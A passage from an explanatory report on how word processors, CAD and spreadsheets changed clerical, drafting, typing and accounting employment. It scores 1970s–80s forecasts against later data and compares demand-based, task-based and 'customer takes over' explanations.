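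Employers that adopted software also asked for more education and experience. The Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more of office and administrative support workers* notes that these employers added tasks from more skilled office jobs but kept the traditional duties. Secretaries' jobs had broadened in much the same way in the 1990s.

Dillender and Forsythe also compared local labour markets. Because a booming city might both buy more software and hire more office staff, they used national patterns of adoption to isolate the effect of the technology. An earlier version of their paper, *Computerization of white collar jobs*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in technology use, roughly the difference between an average area and one well above average, reduced office support employment by about one percentage point. These occupations made up about 13 percent of American jobs at the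 time, so a loss of one percentage point of all employment would be about one office support job in thirteen.

Among the office support workers who remained, wages for college-educated women rose by over 3 percent, and graduates gained about 5 percent relative to colleagues without degrees. Dillender and Forsythe concluded that the software mostly made office support workers more productive and, to a lesser extent, replaced them. But they also found that it lowered wages elsewhere in the local market, for workers with and without degrees, so part of the relative gain came from other people earning less. Total employment rose, and most of the new jobs went to college-educated women.

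The study covers a period that began long after most typist jobs had disappeared, so it cannot show what the first word processors did. Many of the advertisements also appeared during or after the recession of 2007 to 2009, which complicates the results. Employers with plenty of applicants can ask for a degree whether or not the work requires one. Comparing adopters with non-adopters reduces this problem but may not remove it.

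Forsythe told the University of Illinois that local job growth came from the white-collar occupations that office staff support. She expected office support itself to keep shrinking for a while, but she thought the remaining jobs would be harder to automate because they now combined so many different tasks.

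## What did critics and forecasters predict in the 1970s and 1980s, and were they right?

Critics in the 1970s and 1980s worried mostly about the quality of jobs. They expected the new machines to make work duller and more closely supervised. Forecasters estimated how many jobs would remain. Both groups saw that routine office and drafting work was at risk. The forecasters made their largest mistakes about managers and typists. Some expected management jobs to decline, and the US government expected the number of typists to grow.

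### Would the work get worse?

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) gave the critics their main argument. Workers who know a job better than their manager have some control over how they do it, and are hard to replace. Braverman argued that employers therefore use machines and new procedures to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. They can then give workers simpler tasks, hire people with less training, pay them less and watch them more closely. This claim became known as deskilling. In 1981 Hanauer applied it to word processing, and expected the secretary's job to break up into more boring and even worse-paid jobs.

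Mike Cooley, an Irish design engineer at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, made a similar case about CAD in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). He feared that the computer would set a designer's pace, as the assembly line set a factory worker's. Cooley was a past president of TASS, the British drafters' union, which resisted employers who wanted to introduce shift work and timed tasks with the new equipment. The worry about shifts was reasonable, since Kaplinsky found firms running CAD terminals in shifts to recover the equipment's cost.

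American office workers had less power to resist. Working Women, an association later called 9to5, joined with a service workers' union to form Local 925 and recruit clerical staff, but only 6 percent of clerical workers in private industry belonged to a union. According to Hanauer, fewer than a fifth of union contracts mentioned technological change, and most of those that did only eased changes managers had already decided on. After a strike of four and a half months, one union won a limit on work speed and production quotas for screen operators at the insurer Blue Shield in California.

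In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), the sociologist Paul Attewell reviewed the evidence for deskilling and objected that much of it came from case studies of particular workplaces, which cannot show that skill is falling across the whole workforce.

Similar computers had opposite effects in different insurance companies. The Office of Technology Assessment described large property insurers where skilled clerks took over work that raters and underwriting assistants used to do, and unskilled clerical work largely disappeared. Insurers that sold standard policies in high volume employed many routine data entry clerks and a few professionals for difficult cases. A critic who visited only the second kind of firm would have found strong evidence of deskilling.

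The critics were right about many word processing centres, where operators had less varied work and less control over their time. But deskilling as a general rule does not fit the later evidence well. Drafters who used CAD still needed to know how to build things, and employers began asking office staff for more education. The critics also expected employers to keep typists in worse jobs, but most typing jobs disappeared.

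### Would there be enough work?

Some writers expected mass unemployment. *The future of work* (Levitan and Johnson, 1982) collected several of these forecasts. Two British authors, Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, had predicted the collapse of work. A Carnegie-Mellon study held that automation would eventually affect 38 million of America's 50 million white-collar jobs, while a Xerox vice president guessed 20 to 30 million by 1990. Nobody could later prove these numbers wrong, because "affected" could mean anything from getting a new keyboard to losing a job.

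Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, was among the most prominent pessimists. In September 1982 he wrote in *Scientific American* that human labour would probably not remain the main factor of production. The next year he compared workers to farm horses. Feeding the horses fewer oats could not delay their replacement by tractors, and Leontief saw word processors replacing secretarial staff in the same way.

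American unemployment was above 10 percent when the essay appeared, but it later fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). The steady rise that Leontief feared did not happen, though income inequality did increase, as he had also feared. The post describes the earlier decline in farm employment as extremely disruptive too. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s and only 2 to 3 percent fifty years later.

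### Leontief and Duchin's forecast

Leontief's model produced a less gloomy forecast than his essays did. He built it with Faye Duchin at New York University, and they published the results in 1984. It was an input-output model, which lists how much labour, material and equipment each industry needs to produce one unit of output. They estimated how automation would change those amounts, then calculated how many workers the economy would need.

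They compared a future of rapid automation with one in which automation stopped in 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the results for 2000. The last column below combines the forecast shares with the forecast growth in all jobs:

| Group | Jobs in 2000, compared with no further automation | Share of jobs in 1978 | Forecast share in 2000 | Implied change in jobs, 1978–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
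| Professionals | 21.5% more | 15.6% | 19.8% | +123% |
| Managers | 41% fewer | 9.5% | 7.2% | +33% |
| Clerical workers | 45% fewer | 17.8% | 11.4% | +13% |
| All jobs | 11.4% fewer | 100% | 100% | +76% |

"45 percent fewer clerical workers" therefore meant 45 percent fewer than there would have been in 2000 without further automation. Without it, their number would have roughly doubled from 1978, while in this scenario it would still grow by 13 percent.

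The scenario also needed more workers than the country was likely to have. Leontief and Duchin produced another version with 17.8 percent less demand for goods and services in 2000, so that the available workforce could meet it. The mix of occupations stayed much the same, which implies at least 7 percent fewer clerical workers than in 1978.

Their estimate for secretaries shows how much depended on judgement. They assumed the following for 2000, compared with 1977:

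1. Word processing affects 70 percent of secretaries and 80 percent of those secretaries' time, and saves 80 percent of that time. The saving is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448.
2. Other office technology affects 35 percent of secretaries and 45 percent of their time, and saves 75 percent of it. The saving is 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.118.
3. Together these save about 57 percent of secretaries' labour and leave 43 percent.

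For the wider group of secretaries, typists and stenographers, the model used 0.45, meaning work that took 100 hours in 1977 would take 45 in 2000. Adding the two savings may count some time twice, because 80 percent and 45 percent of one person's week add up to more than a week. If the second saving applies only to the labour left after the first, the total is 51 percent instead of 57.

The 80 percent share of time matters much more. Replacing it with 19 percent, Kleinschrod's figure for typing and proofreading, cuts the estimated saving in secretaries' labour from 45 percent to about 11 percent.

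The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey shows roughly what happened, although its occupational groups differ somewhat from the model's. It counted about 16.4 million clerical workers in 1983 and 18.7 million in 2000. Their share of employment fell from 16 to 14 percent, a much smaller drop than Leontief and Duchin expected. The share of professionals and technicians rose to about 19 percent, close to the forecast. Managers' share rose from about 11 to 15 percent instead of falling as forecast, though some of that rise may reflect more generous job titles.

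The forecast growth in the number of clerical workers was nearly right, but only because two errors offset each other. Leontief and Duchin overestimated both how much automation would reduce the need for clerical labour by 2000 and how much total employment would grow. According to the Rockefeller Institute, US private employment grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2018. Over 22 years, that rate would add about 36 percent, about half of the 76 percent they forecast.

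### Other forecasts for office workers

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied clerical jobs in banking and insurance for the US Department of Labor. They asked industry experts which technologies were coming, and estimated how much time each would save on particular tasks. They predicted that from 1980 to 2000 clerical employment would fall by 22 percent in insurance and 10 percent in banking.

Hunt and Hunt disagreed in 1986, finding "no persuasive evidence" of a significant future decline in clerical jobs. They attributed about 3 million of the roughly 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982 to growth in the whole economy, and another 600,000 to faster growth in the industries that employed many clerks. At most 450,000 were added because clerks became a larger share of the staff within industries. If automation had already been replacing clerks on a large scale, that share should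 have fallen. It did fall in a few industries, notably finance, but there the other two causes added more than six times as many jobs as the falling share removed.

Hunt and Hunt were right that clerical jobs would not fall significantly in the next few years. But they doubted that clerical employment could grow much more slowly than average over the following decade. Between 1983 and 2000, clerical employment grew by 14 percent, while total employment grew by a third.

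The Office of Technology Assessment was more pessimistic. In 1985 it expected the number of office jobs to level off by 2000 and possibly begin to fall. Clerical jobs did fall, but later than the forecast suggested. The share of American jobs in office support fell by nearly half between 1980 and 2022. Total employment grew over that period, so this implies roughly a seventh fewer office support jobs.

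Official projections were more optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 15 to 19 percent more typists in 1995 than in 1982, for a total of more than 1.1 million. By about 2000 there were only some 250,000. It also projected 13 to 18 percent more bookkeepers who kept records by hand, because it expected a rapid increase in business to outweigh the effect of computers.

These errors came partly from the bureau's method. The bureau forecast each industry's growth and then assumed the industry would employ roughly the same mix of occupations as before, with some adjustments for technology. A forecast of growth in insurance, for example, raised the projected number of typists.

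The same method gave about the right number for accountants. The bureau projected that their number would grow 38 to 44 percent, to about 1.2 million in 1995, and the household survey counted 1.29 million full-time accountants in 2000. But the bureau had explicitly assumed that no technological change would affect accountants' employment, so its projection did not account for the spreadsheet.

The bureau's analysts did better when they described technology in words. GAO's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), a study by congressional auditors, compiled these descriptions from the bureau's careers handbook. It listed drafters and bookkeeping workers among 33 occupations that automation would hurt, and accountants and several kinds of engineer among 26 that it would help. All of those judgements hold up. But the bureau never estimated the size of the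 effects, and it still expected 22 of the 33 threatened occupations to grow.

### Forecasts for drafters and engineers

Forecasters disagreed about future demand for engineers. The Electronic Industries Association surveyed 815 factories and predicted a shortage of 113,000 electrical and computer engineers by 1987. The National Science Foundation thought electrical engineers would be scarce only if the economy grew and military spending was high. A large aerospace firm expected automation to cut its need for engineers and related technical staff by as much as a third.

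The Office of Technology Assessment took a middle position in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*. It expected demand for engineers to rise during the 1980s, but thought automation would later slow the growth of engineering jobs in manufacturing because each engineer would produce more and technicians would take over some of the work. The number of engineers has since grown more slowly than total employment, which is consistent with this forecast but does not show that automation was the cause.

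The office forecast that CAD would reduce the need for drafters, but it expected demand for existing drafters to continue "for quite some time", because employers tended to retrain them to use CAD. Its forecast fits the later figures better than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that the number of drafters would grow by 2 to 8 percent between 1982 and 1995.

### The forecasts scored

The outcome columns below use the closest available counts, so small differences mean little.

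| Forecaster | Prediction | Around 2000 | Latest figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | Clerical share of jobs falls from 17.8% to 11.4% by 2000 | About 14% | 6.8% in 2022, on a different definition | Right direction, too early |
| Leontief and Duchin | Managers' share falls from 9.5% to 7.2% by 2000 | About 15% | No comparable count | Wrong |
| Leontief and Duchin | Professionals' share rises from 15.6% to 19.8% by 2000 | About 19% | No comparable count | Right |
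| Georgia Tech | Clerical jobs fall 22% in insurance and 10% in banking, 1980–2000 | No comparable count | No comparable count | Cannot be scored |
| Hunt and Hunt | No significant fall in clerical jobs | 14% more than in 1983 | Fewer than in 1980 | Right at first, wrong later |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Office jobs level off and may start to fall by 2000 | Clerical jobs and managers' jobs both up | Fewer clerical jobs than in 1980 | Too early for clerks, wrong for managers |
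| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 15–19% more typists, 1982–95 | About 250,000, down from 800,000 in 1980 | About 45,000 | Wrong |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 38–44% more accountants, 1982–95 | 1.29 million full-time | 1.45 million full-time | Right |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 13–18% more hand bookkeepers, 1982–95 | 1.11 million full-time accounting clerks | 890,000 full-time accounting clerks | Probably wrong |
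| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2–8% more drafters, 1982–95 | 216,000 in 2002, down from 326,000 in 1990 | 180,200 | Unclear for 1995, wrong soon after |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1984) | Fewer drafters unless design work grows | 216,000 in 2002 | 180,200 | Right |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1984) | More engineers in the 1980s, slower growth later | 1.5 million in 2006, up from 1.2 million in the early 1980s | About 1.7 million | Broadly right |

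### Where the errors came from

Some forecasters misjudged what the technology could do. One writer quoted by the Rockefeller Institute predicted in 1987 that "silicon secretaries" able to take dictation and edit letters would be coming into wide use by 2000. Experts can also misjudge what a job involves. In a 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, and the researchers labelled accountants as fully automatable. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, objected that accountants interpret records, interview staff and give advice. They found that predictions based on these labels explained changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 no better than a simple division of jobs into routine and non-routine.

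Forecasters were wrong more often about timing. Levitan and Johnson argued in 1982 that firms would not scrap working equipment all at once, and that the cost of new machines would slow their spread. They were writing mainly about robots, but the same was true of CAD, which many drafting offices still lacked in the early 1990s.

The forecasts' assumptions about demand were another weak point. The Georgia Tech researchers assumed that banking and insurance would each grow by about 3 percent a year, however cheap office work became. Leontief and Duchin took their demand figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hunt and Hunt objected that a revolution in office technology would lower prices and create new services, so it made no sense to hold demand fixed. The Office of Technology Assessment criticized Leontief and Duchin's model for ignoring imports and so assuming that American workers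 would make everything Americans bought.

The worst forecast was for typists. The bureau expected employers to want typists who could use the new equipment, but managers learned to use it and did their own typing. Even Levitan and Johnson, who were right to doubt predictions of rapid job losses, thought most executives would not want to give up the convenience of a personal secretary.

The Office of Technology Assessment noticed that some professionals were starting to type their own documents, and that many liked the control this gave them. But it expected employers to cut middle managers and professionals before clerks, because they would save more by passing professional tasks down to lower-paid clerical staff. Sassone's case studies, which began the same year, found companies cutting support staff and leaving professionals to do the clerical work.

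## Why did some occupations shrink while others grew?

The time a tool saves is not enough to predict what will happen to jobs. CAD made drafting about three times as fast and the number of drafters fell, but spreadsheets sped up accountants' arithmetic far more and the number of accountants grew. The difference may depend partly on how much more of the work people buy once it is cheaper, which tasks the tool leaves to the worker, and whether customers can use the tool themselves.

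### Cheaper work and extra demand

When a tool makes workers faster, each piece of work needs less labour. The work also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand, often written as ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand elastic if ε is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Suppose labour is the only cost, competition forces firms to pass on any saving, and productivity rises by a factor of g.

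1. The price falls to 1/g of its old level.
2. Customers buy g^ε times as much.
3. Each unit needs only 1/g as much labour, so employment becomes g^ε ÷ g, or g^(ε−1), times its old level.

A tool with a productivity ratio of 3:1 gives g = 3:

| Elasticity (ε) | Quantity bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 times as much | 0.58 of its old level |
| 1 | 3 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.20 times as much | 1.73 times its old level |

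The same tool can therefore remove more than two fifths of the jobs or add nearly three quarters, depending only on the customers.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this rule and applies it to the American textile, steel and car industries. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell. Mills weaving broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

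Bessen, an economist at Boston University, thinks demand for cloth was elastic at first and became inelastic as cloth got cheaper. People who can barely afford cloth buy it only for the most valuable uses, such as a first set of clothes. When the price falls, they also buy it for many other uses, such as curtains. Eventually they have enough cloth for nearly everything they want, and further price cuts barely increase sales. An occupation that grew with its first tools may therefore shrink with later ones.

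In 1979 there was probably a lot of unmet demand for financial analysis, as there had been for cloth in 1810. VisiCalc lowered the cost of analysis enough to make many more questions worth asking. But the amount of bookkeeping depends mostly on the amount of business, since each sale needs only one set of entries, however cheap they become. This would explain how spreadsheets could add work for accountants while accounting packages took work away from clerks.

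This account is plausible, but the elasticities are guesses. It would be circular to infer from the growth in accountants' numbers that demand for their work was elastic, and then use that elasticity to explain the growth. Accountants' recollections of clients asking more questions are independent evidence, but they don't show whether the elasticity was above or below 1.

### A small part of a large bill

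The calculation above also assumes that labour is the only cost, which is badly wrong for support work such as drafting. Clients buy drawings only because they want a factory or a bridge, and the drawings are a small part of the bill.

Suppose drafting makes up 5 percent of a project's cost. Tripling drafters' productivity reduces that to 1.7 percent of the original cost, so the project becomes 3.3 percent cheaper. Even if demand for projects is elastic, with a price elasticity (ε) of 1.5, clients order only about 5 percent more of them. Each project needs a third of the drafting labour it used to, so drafting jobs fall to about 0.35 (1.05 ÷ 3) of their old level. For extra projects alone to keep drafting jobs at their old level, ε would have to be above 32.

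More drawings per project could save them too. In this example, each project would have to use almost three times as many.

A fuller formula covers both possibilities. Let S be the occupation's share of total cost, and let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how readily firms replace other inputs with the occupation's work in each project when that work becomes relatively cheaper. A one percent rise in the occupation's productivity changes its employment by about (σ − 1) + S(ε − σ) percent. If the occupation is the only cost, S is 1 and the result is ε − 1, as before. If S is close to zero, the result is close to σ − 1, and it hardly matters how demand for the finished product responds to price.

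The 5 percent figure is invented but realistic, since Kaplinsky put all design work at about 15 percent of production costs. The wages of accounting clerks and typists were also a small part of most firms' costs.

Structural engineers were also a small share of the cost, yet faster calculation did not cut their jobs, so a small share is not enough to make an occupation shrink. The difference has to come from σ. Builders usually need only one correct set of drawings, although clients do ask for more variations. Further analysis can keep making a structure lighter or safer, and engineers did use much more of it. At the leading manufacturers that the National Research Council visited, analysis increased enough to offset a threefold gain in speed, but the average firm may have added much less.

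In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) builds a model from the same three quantities and tests it on 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. He compared each occupation's growth with the share of its workers who told surveys they used a computer at work. An occupation with the average share, 42 percent, grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than an otherwise similar occupation without computers. Some of that growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, and the net gain was 0.45 percentage points a year.

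Bessen found that an occupation's growth in one decade did not predict its computer use in the next, which makes it less likely that occupations used more computers because they were already growing. He does not claim to have proved that computers caused the growth. The result is good evidence against the idea that computers generally destroy the jobs of the people who use them, but it does not reliably predict what happens to any one occupation. Drafters and accounting clerks used computers heavily, and their numbers still fell.

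### The tasks that remain

Demand explains how much work there is, but to explain what the work consists of and how much it pays, economists look at the separate tasks in a job.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) divides tasks into routine and non-routine ones. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Adding up a ledger is routine, but working out why a customer has not paid is non-routine because nobody can write down rules that cover every case. How hard people find a task does not determine its category. Long division is routine, while driving through city traffic, which most adults manage easily, was non-routine for the computers of 2003.

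Their model makes three assumptions. Computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. The two kinds of task cannot fully replace each other. And having more routine work done makes non-routine work more productive, as a lawyer's research improves with a faster search of the records. In its simplest form:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

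Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of non-routine work. Suppose β is 0.5 and cheap computers triple the amount of routine work. Output then rises by a factor of √3, or 1.73, and so does the value of an extra hour of non-routine work. In the model, a computer can perfectly replace people who do routine work, so employers will not pay them more than the computer would cost for the same work. As computers get cheaper, routine workers' pay falls, and those who can move to non-routine tasks do so.

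American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this fairly well. Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. The shift was small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. Much of the change also happened inside occupations that kept their names. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* gives the example of secretaries. An older edition of the government's careers handbook described them typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, while the 2000 edition described them training new staff and doing research on the internet.

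The task model works well for bookkeepers, whose calculations Autor and colleagues give as an example of what computers took over. It also fits accountants and engineers, who gave up arithmetic but kept the work that needed judgement. It fits typists less well. Autor and colleagues give scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of something computers could not read, and a manager's handwritten draft was no easier. Word processors removed the routine work of retyping, but someone still had to read the drafts. By this reasoning, typists should have kept that part of their job, but they lost it because managers stopped writing drafts by hand.

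### Two kinds of clerk

The task model has another limitation. It treats two occupations alike if they have similar amounts of routine work, whatever else they contain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from two occupations that this approach cannot tell apart. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks compiled stock lists, worked out prices and checked goods against their specifications. Computers took over many of these tasks in both jobs, with opposite results:

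| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that whether an occupation shrank or grew depended on how much expertise its remaining tasks required after automation. They define expertise as the ability to do specialised tasks that most workers cannot do without training. Once basic bookkeeping was automated, accounting clerks spent more of their time on problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks no longer had to do pricing and record-keeping, so they mostly counted, weighed and stocked goods, which almost anyone can do.

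Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they need. It assumes workers can do every task up to their own level and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks machines have not taken over. If 100 workers are spread evenly over ten levels of expertise, and a job consists of tasks at levels 2, 4 and 7, only the 40 workers at levels 7 to 10 can do it. If a machine takes over the level 7 task, the hardest remaining task is at level 4, so 70 workers qualify. More people enter the job and its pay falls. If the machine takes over the level 2 task instead, the same 40 workers qualify, but they now spend all their time on harder work, produce more and earn more.

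To test this, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used the words in official job descriptions. People in a trade develop special terms for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a task probably needs expertise if its description contains words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong to one field. "Luminance" is nearly a thousand times rarer than "color" in American school and college texts, according to a guide to their vocabulary. They scored each task by averaging the scores of its words, and each occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks.

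The measure is crude but useful. "Mop" is a fairly rare word in print even though mopping takes little training, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Managers still score too low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans". Even so, in 2018 an occupation one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 36 percent more. The relationship remained after they allowed for differences in education.

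They then compared descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches tasks by meaning even if the wording has changed. They counted unmatched tasks from 1977 as removed and unmatched tasks from 2018 as added. When these changes raised the expertise an occupation required, its pay tended to rise and its employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade went with about 2 percent higher pay and 5 percent fewer jobs. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

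These are averages, and occupations vary widely around them. Taken alone, changes in expertise account for only about 2 percent of the differences in job growth between occupations and less than 4 percent of the differences in pay growth. In a stricter test, Autor and Thompson used the routine tasks each occupation had in 1977 to predict how automation would affect it. The predictions for pay held up, but those for employment were statistically significant only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They had reasons to do so, since imports or nearly complete automation probably explain the losses, but many workers worry about their occupation nearly vanishing in this way.

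Typists are also missing from the stricter test, because Autor and Thompson classified all of the typists' 1977 tasks as routine, which leaves no remaining tasks to score.

### Scarce skills or too little work?

Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand for every occupation's work is elastic, so greater productivity can never leave too little for people to do. But they acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks, their main case, fell.

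Saturated demand seems likely to be at least part of the answer. In the formal model, removing the easy tasks disqualifies no one, as the example with 100 workers shows. The number of people in the job stays the same, so the job shrinks only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. But the number of accounting clerks fell by 31 percent while the workforce grew. Either employers added tasks that some clerks could not do, or they needed fewer clerks. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because each sale needs to be posted only once.

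Clerks' real hourly pay rose by 39 percent between 1980 and 2018, compared with roughly a quarter for all workers. This is evidence against the idea that employers simply needed fewer clerks, which should have put downward pressure on pay. Some of the rise may have come from firms keeping their best-qualified clerks and letting the others go, which would raise average pay even if no individual got more. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from raises for individual clerks, but their estimates were not precise enough.

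The growth in the number of inventory clerks also has another possible explanation. Larger shops and more warehouses would have created work for people who handle stock, whether or not computers made the job easier to enter. This would not explain why the clerks earn less.

Other research supports the idea that the remaining tasks become more valuable. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in job advertisements that firms adopting information technology asked for a wider range of skills and offered higher pay to both less skilled and highly skilled workers. Dillender and Forsythe found that employers of office staff did something similar when they started asking for skills in new software.

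Drafters fit only half of the pattern. CAD took over lettering and redrawing, which should have left a smaller and better-paid group who knew how buildings and machines are put together. The group did get smaller, but for most drafters median pay only kept up with inflation between 2002 and 2025. One possible reason is that some of the harder tasks moved to engineers, who could do them once they used CAD too.

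### When the customer takes over the task

Neither demand nor the tasks that remained explains well why typesetters lost their jobs. People wanted as many printed pages as ever, and someone still had to lay them out. Before desktop publishing, a designer sketched a page and sent it to typesetters, who set the type and pasted up the page. The designer then marked corrections and sent it back. From the 1980s, software let designers arrange the type themselves and see each correction at once. In his study of occupations, Bessen describes how employment of typesetters fell and employment of graphic designers rose.

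Typesetters did work for designers, drafters for engineers, and typists for managers. A new tool may end this relationship if the person who needs the work can use it, but not if only the specialist can.

Whether engineers do their own drawings depends partly on the cost of delegating. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to explain a drawing to a drafter and check the result, an engineer's hour costs the firm twice as much as a drafter's, and both draw equally fast. A 20-minute drawing then costs the same either way, because delegating it uses 10 minutes of the engineer's time and 20 of the drafter's, which cost as much as another 10 of the engineer's. It is cheaper for the engineer to do shorter drawings and delegate longer ones.

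Now suppose CAD makes both of them three times as fast. Drawings that used to take up to an hour now take less than 20 minutes, so it makes sense for the engineer to do them instead of delegating them. CAD has moved work from the drafter to the engineer even though it helped both equally. Large drawings are still worth delegating, which fits the Bureau of Labor Statistics' expectation that the less skilled drafters would suffer most.

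In general, it is cheaper for customers to do a task themselves only if it takes them less time than d × E ÷ (E − D), where d is the time they would spend explaining and checking the work, E is their hourly cost and D is the specialist's hourly cost. A manager who costs four times as much as a typist should type only the documents that take less than about 1.3 times as long to type as to explain and check. By that rule, managers should have kept delegating most long documents. Many did not, which is consistent with Sassone's finding that companies cut more support staff than was good for them. Convenience and wanting to control their own text may have mattered to managers as much as cost.

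The timing supports this explanation. Typists nearly disappeared only after managers had their own computers, and drafting declined mainly after CAD moved from expensive shared terminals to ordinary personal computers. In both occupations, machines that made specialists faster eliminated fewer jobs than the cheaper computers that their customers could use themselves.

Bessen's study also provides some statistical support for the idea that computer users took over their colleagues' work. Bessen found that an occupation grew more slowly the more other workers in its industry used computers. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, computer use was associated with a net loss of about 0.4 percent of jobs a year. Only 17 percent of workers in those occupations used a computer, compared with 70 percent in the highest-paid quarter. The study doesn't follow individual tasks from one occupation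 to another, so it cannot confirm that computer users took over the work.

Work that moves to other people in this way has not necessarily been automated. In Bessen's example, a passenger who checks in at an airline kiosk does what a ticket agent used to do, and the total amount of human work may not fall at all. Managers who type slowly may spend more time on a page than a typist would. Complete automation of an occupation is much rarer. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation.

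The work also does not always go to someone better paid. Automated telephone systems reduced the number of switchboard operators, but Bessen (2015) notes that receptionists took over the part of the job that involved talking to people, and their numbers grew.

### Why engineers and accountants kept their customers

A client who wants a bridge still needs a structural engineer, even after buying a finite element program. The client would not know which bars to put in the model or whether to believe the answer, and in most cases could not legally approve the drawings. Design engineers took over simpler analyses from specialists, but this moved work between engineers without changing their total number.

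Access to the tool does not fully explain why typists declined and accountants did not. Managers, bankers and shop owners could all use a spreadsheet, and many began to do calculations that they might otherwise have paid an accountant for. Audit law protected part of accountants' work, since a company cannot audit itself. The rest of their work probably survived because a client who can do the sums may still not know which sums to do, or how the tax authorities will treat the result, whereas typing a letter takes little knowledge that its author lacks.

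QuickBooks and spreadsheets also reached different customers. QuickBooks let shop owners keep their own books, so it replaced some of the bookkeeper's knowledge as well as the labour. A spreadsheet such as Excel adds up whichever column the user chooses, so the user still has to know which one is right.

The idea that customers took over the work explains less about accounting clerks in large companies. When an accounting package posts a sale to four places at once, it does the copying that clerks used to do, and none of that work passes to a manager or an accountant. The older idea of a machine replacing a worker fits better here, together with the limited demand for records.

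### The explanations compared

With three explanations and only six occupations, it is easy to find an explanation that fits each occupation once the outcome is known. A fairer test is to apply every explanation to every occupation and count how often each one fails as well as how often it fits.

Demand is the weakest explanation for what happened to typists. Offices now produce far more typed text than in 1980, especially counting email, but typists did almost none of the extra typing. Looking at which tasks remain is most useful for explaining pay, which the other two explanations mostly leave out. Whether customers can do the work themselves best explains why typists and engineers fared differently, but it gives the wrong answer for accountants. An occupation seems to have been safest when people wanted much more of its work and could not do that work themselves, even with the tool.

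| Occupation and outcome | Demand | Remaining tasks | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters: fewer jobs, steady real pay | Predicts fewer jobs unless each project uses many more drawings. Fits, but does not explain why pay held up | Predicts relatively fewer jobs and higher pay. Wrong on pay for most drafters | Predicts that engineers and architects take the simple drawings. Fits, but does not explain why architectural and civil drafters lost far fewer jobs than mechanical ones |
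| Structural engineers: no separate count, but more engineers overall | Predicts more jobs only if each project uses much more analysis. Fits, but nobody has measured the elasticity | Predicts higher pay and slower job growth. Fits engineers as a whole, but the number of civil engineers has risen by more than half since 1990 | Predicts that the jobs survive, because clients cannot do the work. Fits, but does not explain growth |
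| Accounting clerks: fewer jobs, higher real pay | Predicts fewer jobs, because each sale needs recording only once. Does not explain higher pay | Predicts higher pay and relatively fewer jobs. Does not explain the outright fall in jobs | Predicts that owners of small firms keep their own books. Misses the copying that nobody does any more |
| Accountants: more jobs, roughly in step with the workforce | Predicts more jobs if cheaper analysis brings in enough questions. Fits, but general economic growth could explain most of the increase | Predicts higher pay and slower job growth. Job growth was not clearly slower than average | Predicts that clients with spreadsheets need fewer accountants. Wrong |
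| Typists: almost no jobs left | Predicts that jobs could survive, because people wanted much more typed text. Wrong | Makes no prediction, because no tasks remain | Predicts a collapse once managers have their own computers. Fits, but does not explain the earlier fall in the 1970s |
| Secretaries: a falling share of jobs, with broader work | Predicts little, because typing was a small part of the job | Predicts relatively fewer jobs and higher pay. Fits the later evidence on graduates' pay in office support | Predicts that managers take the typing and leave the rest. Does not explain why jobs kept declining after most of the typing had gone |

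## What happened to displaced workers and to newcomers?

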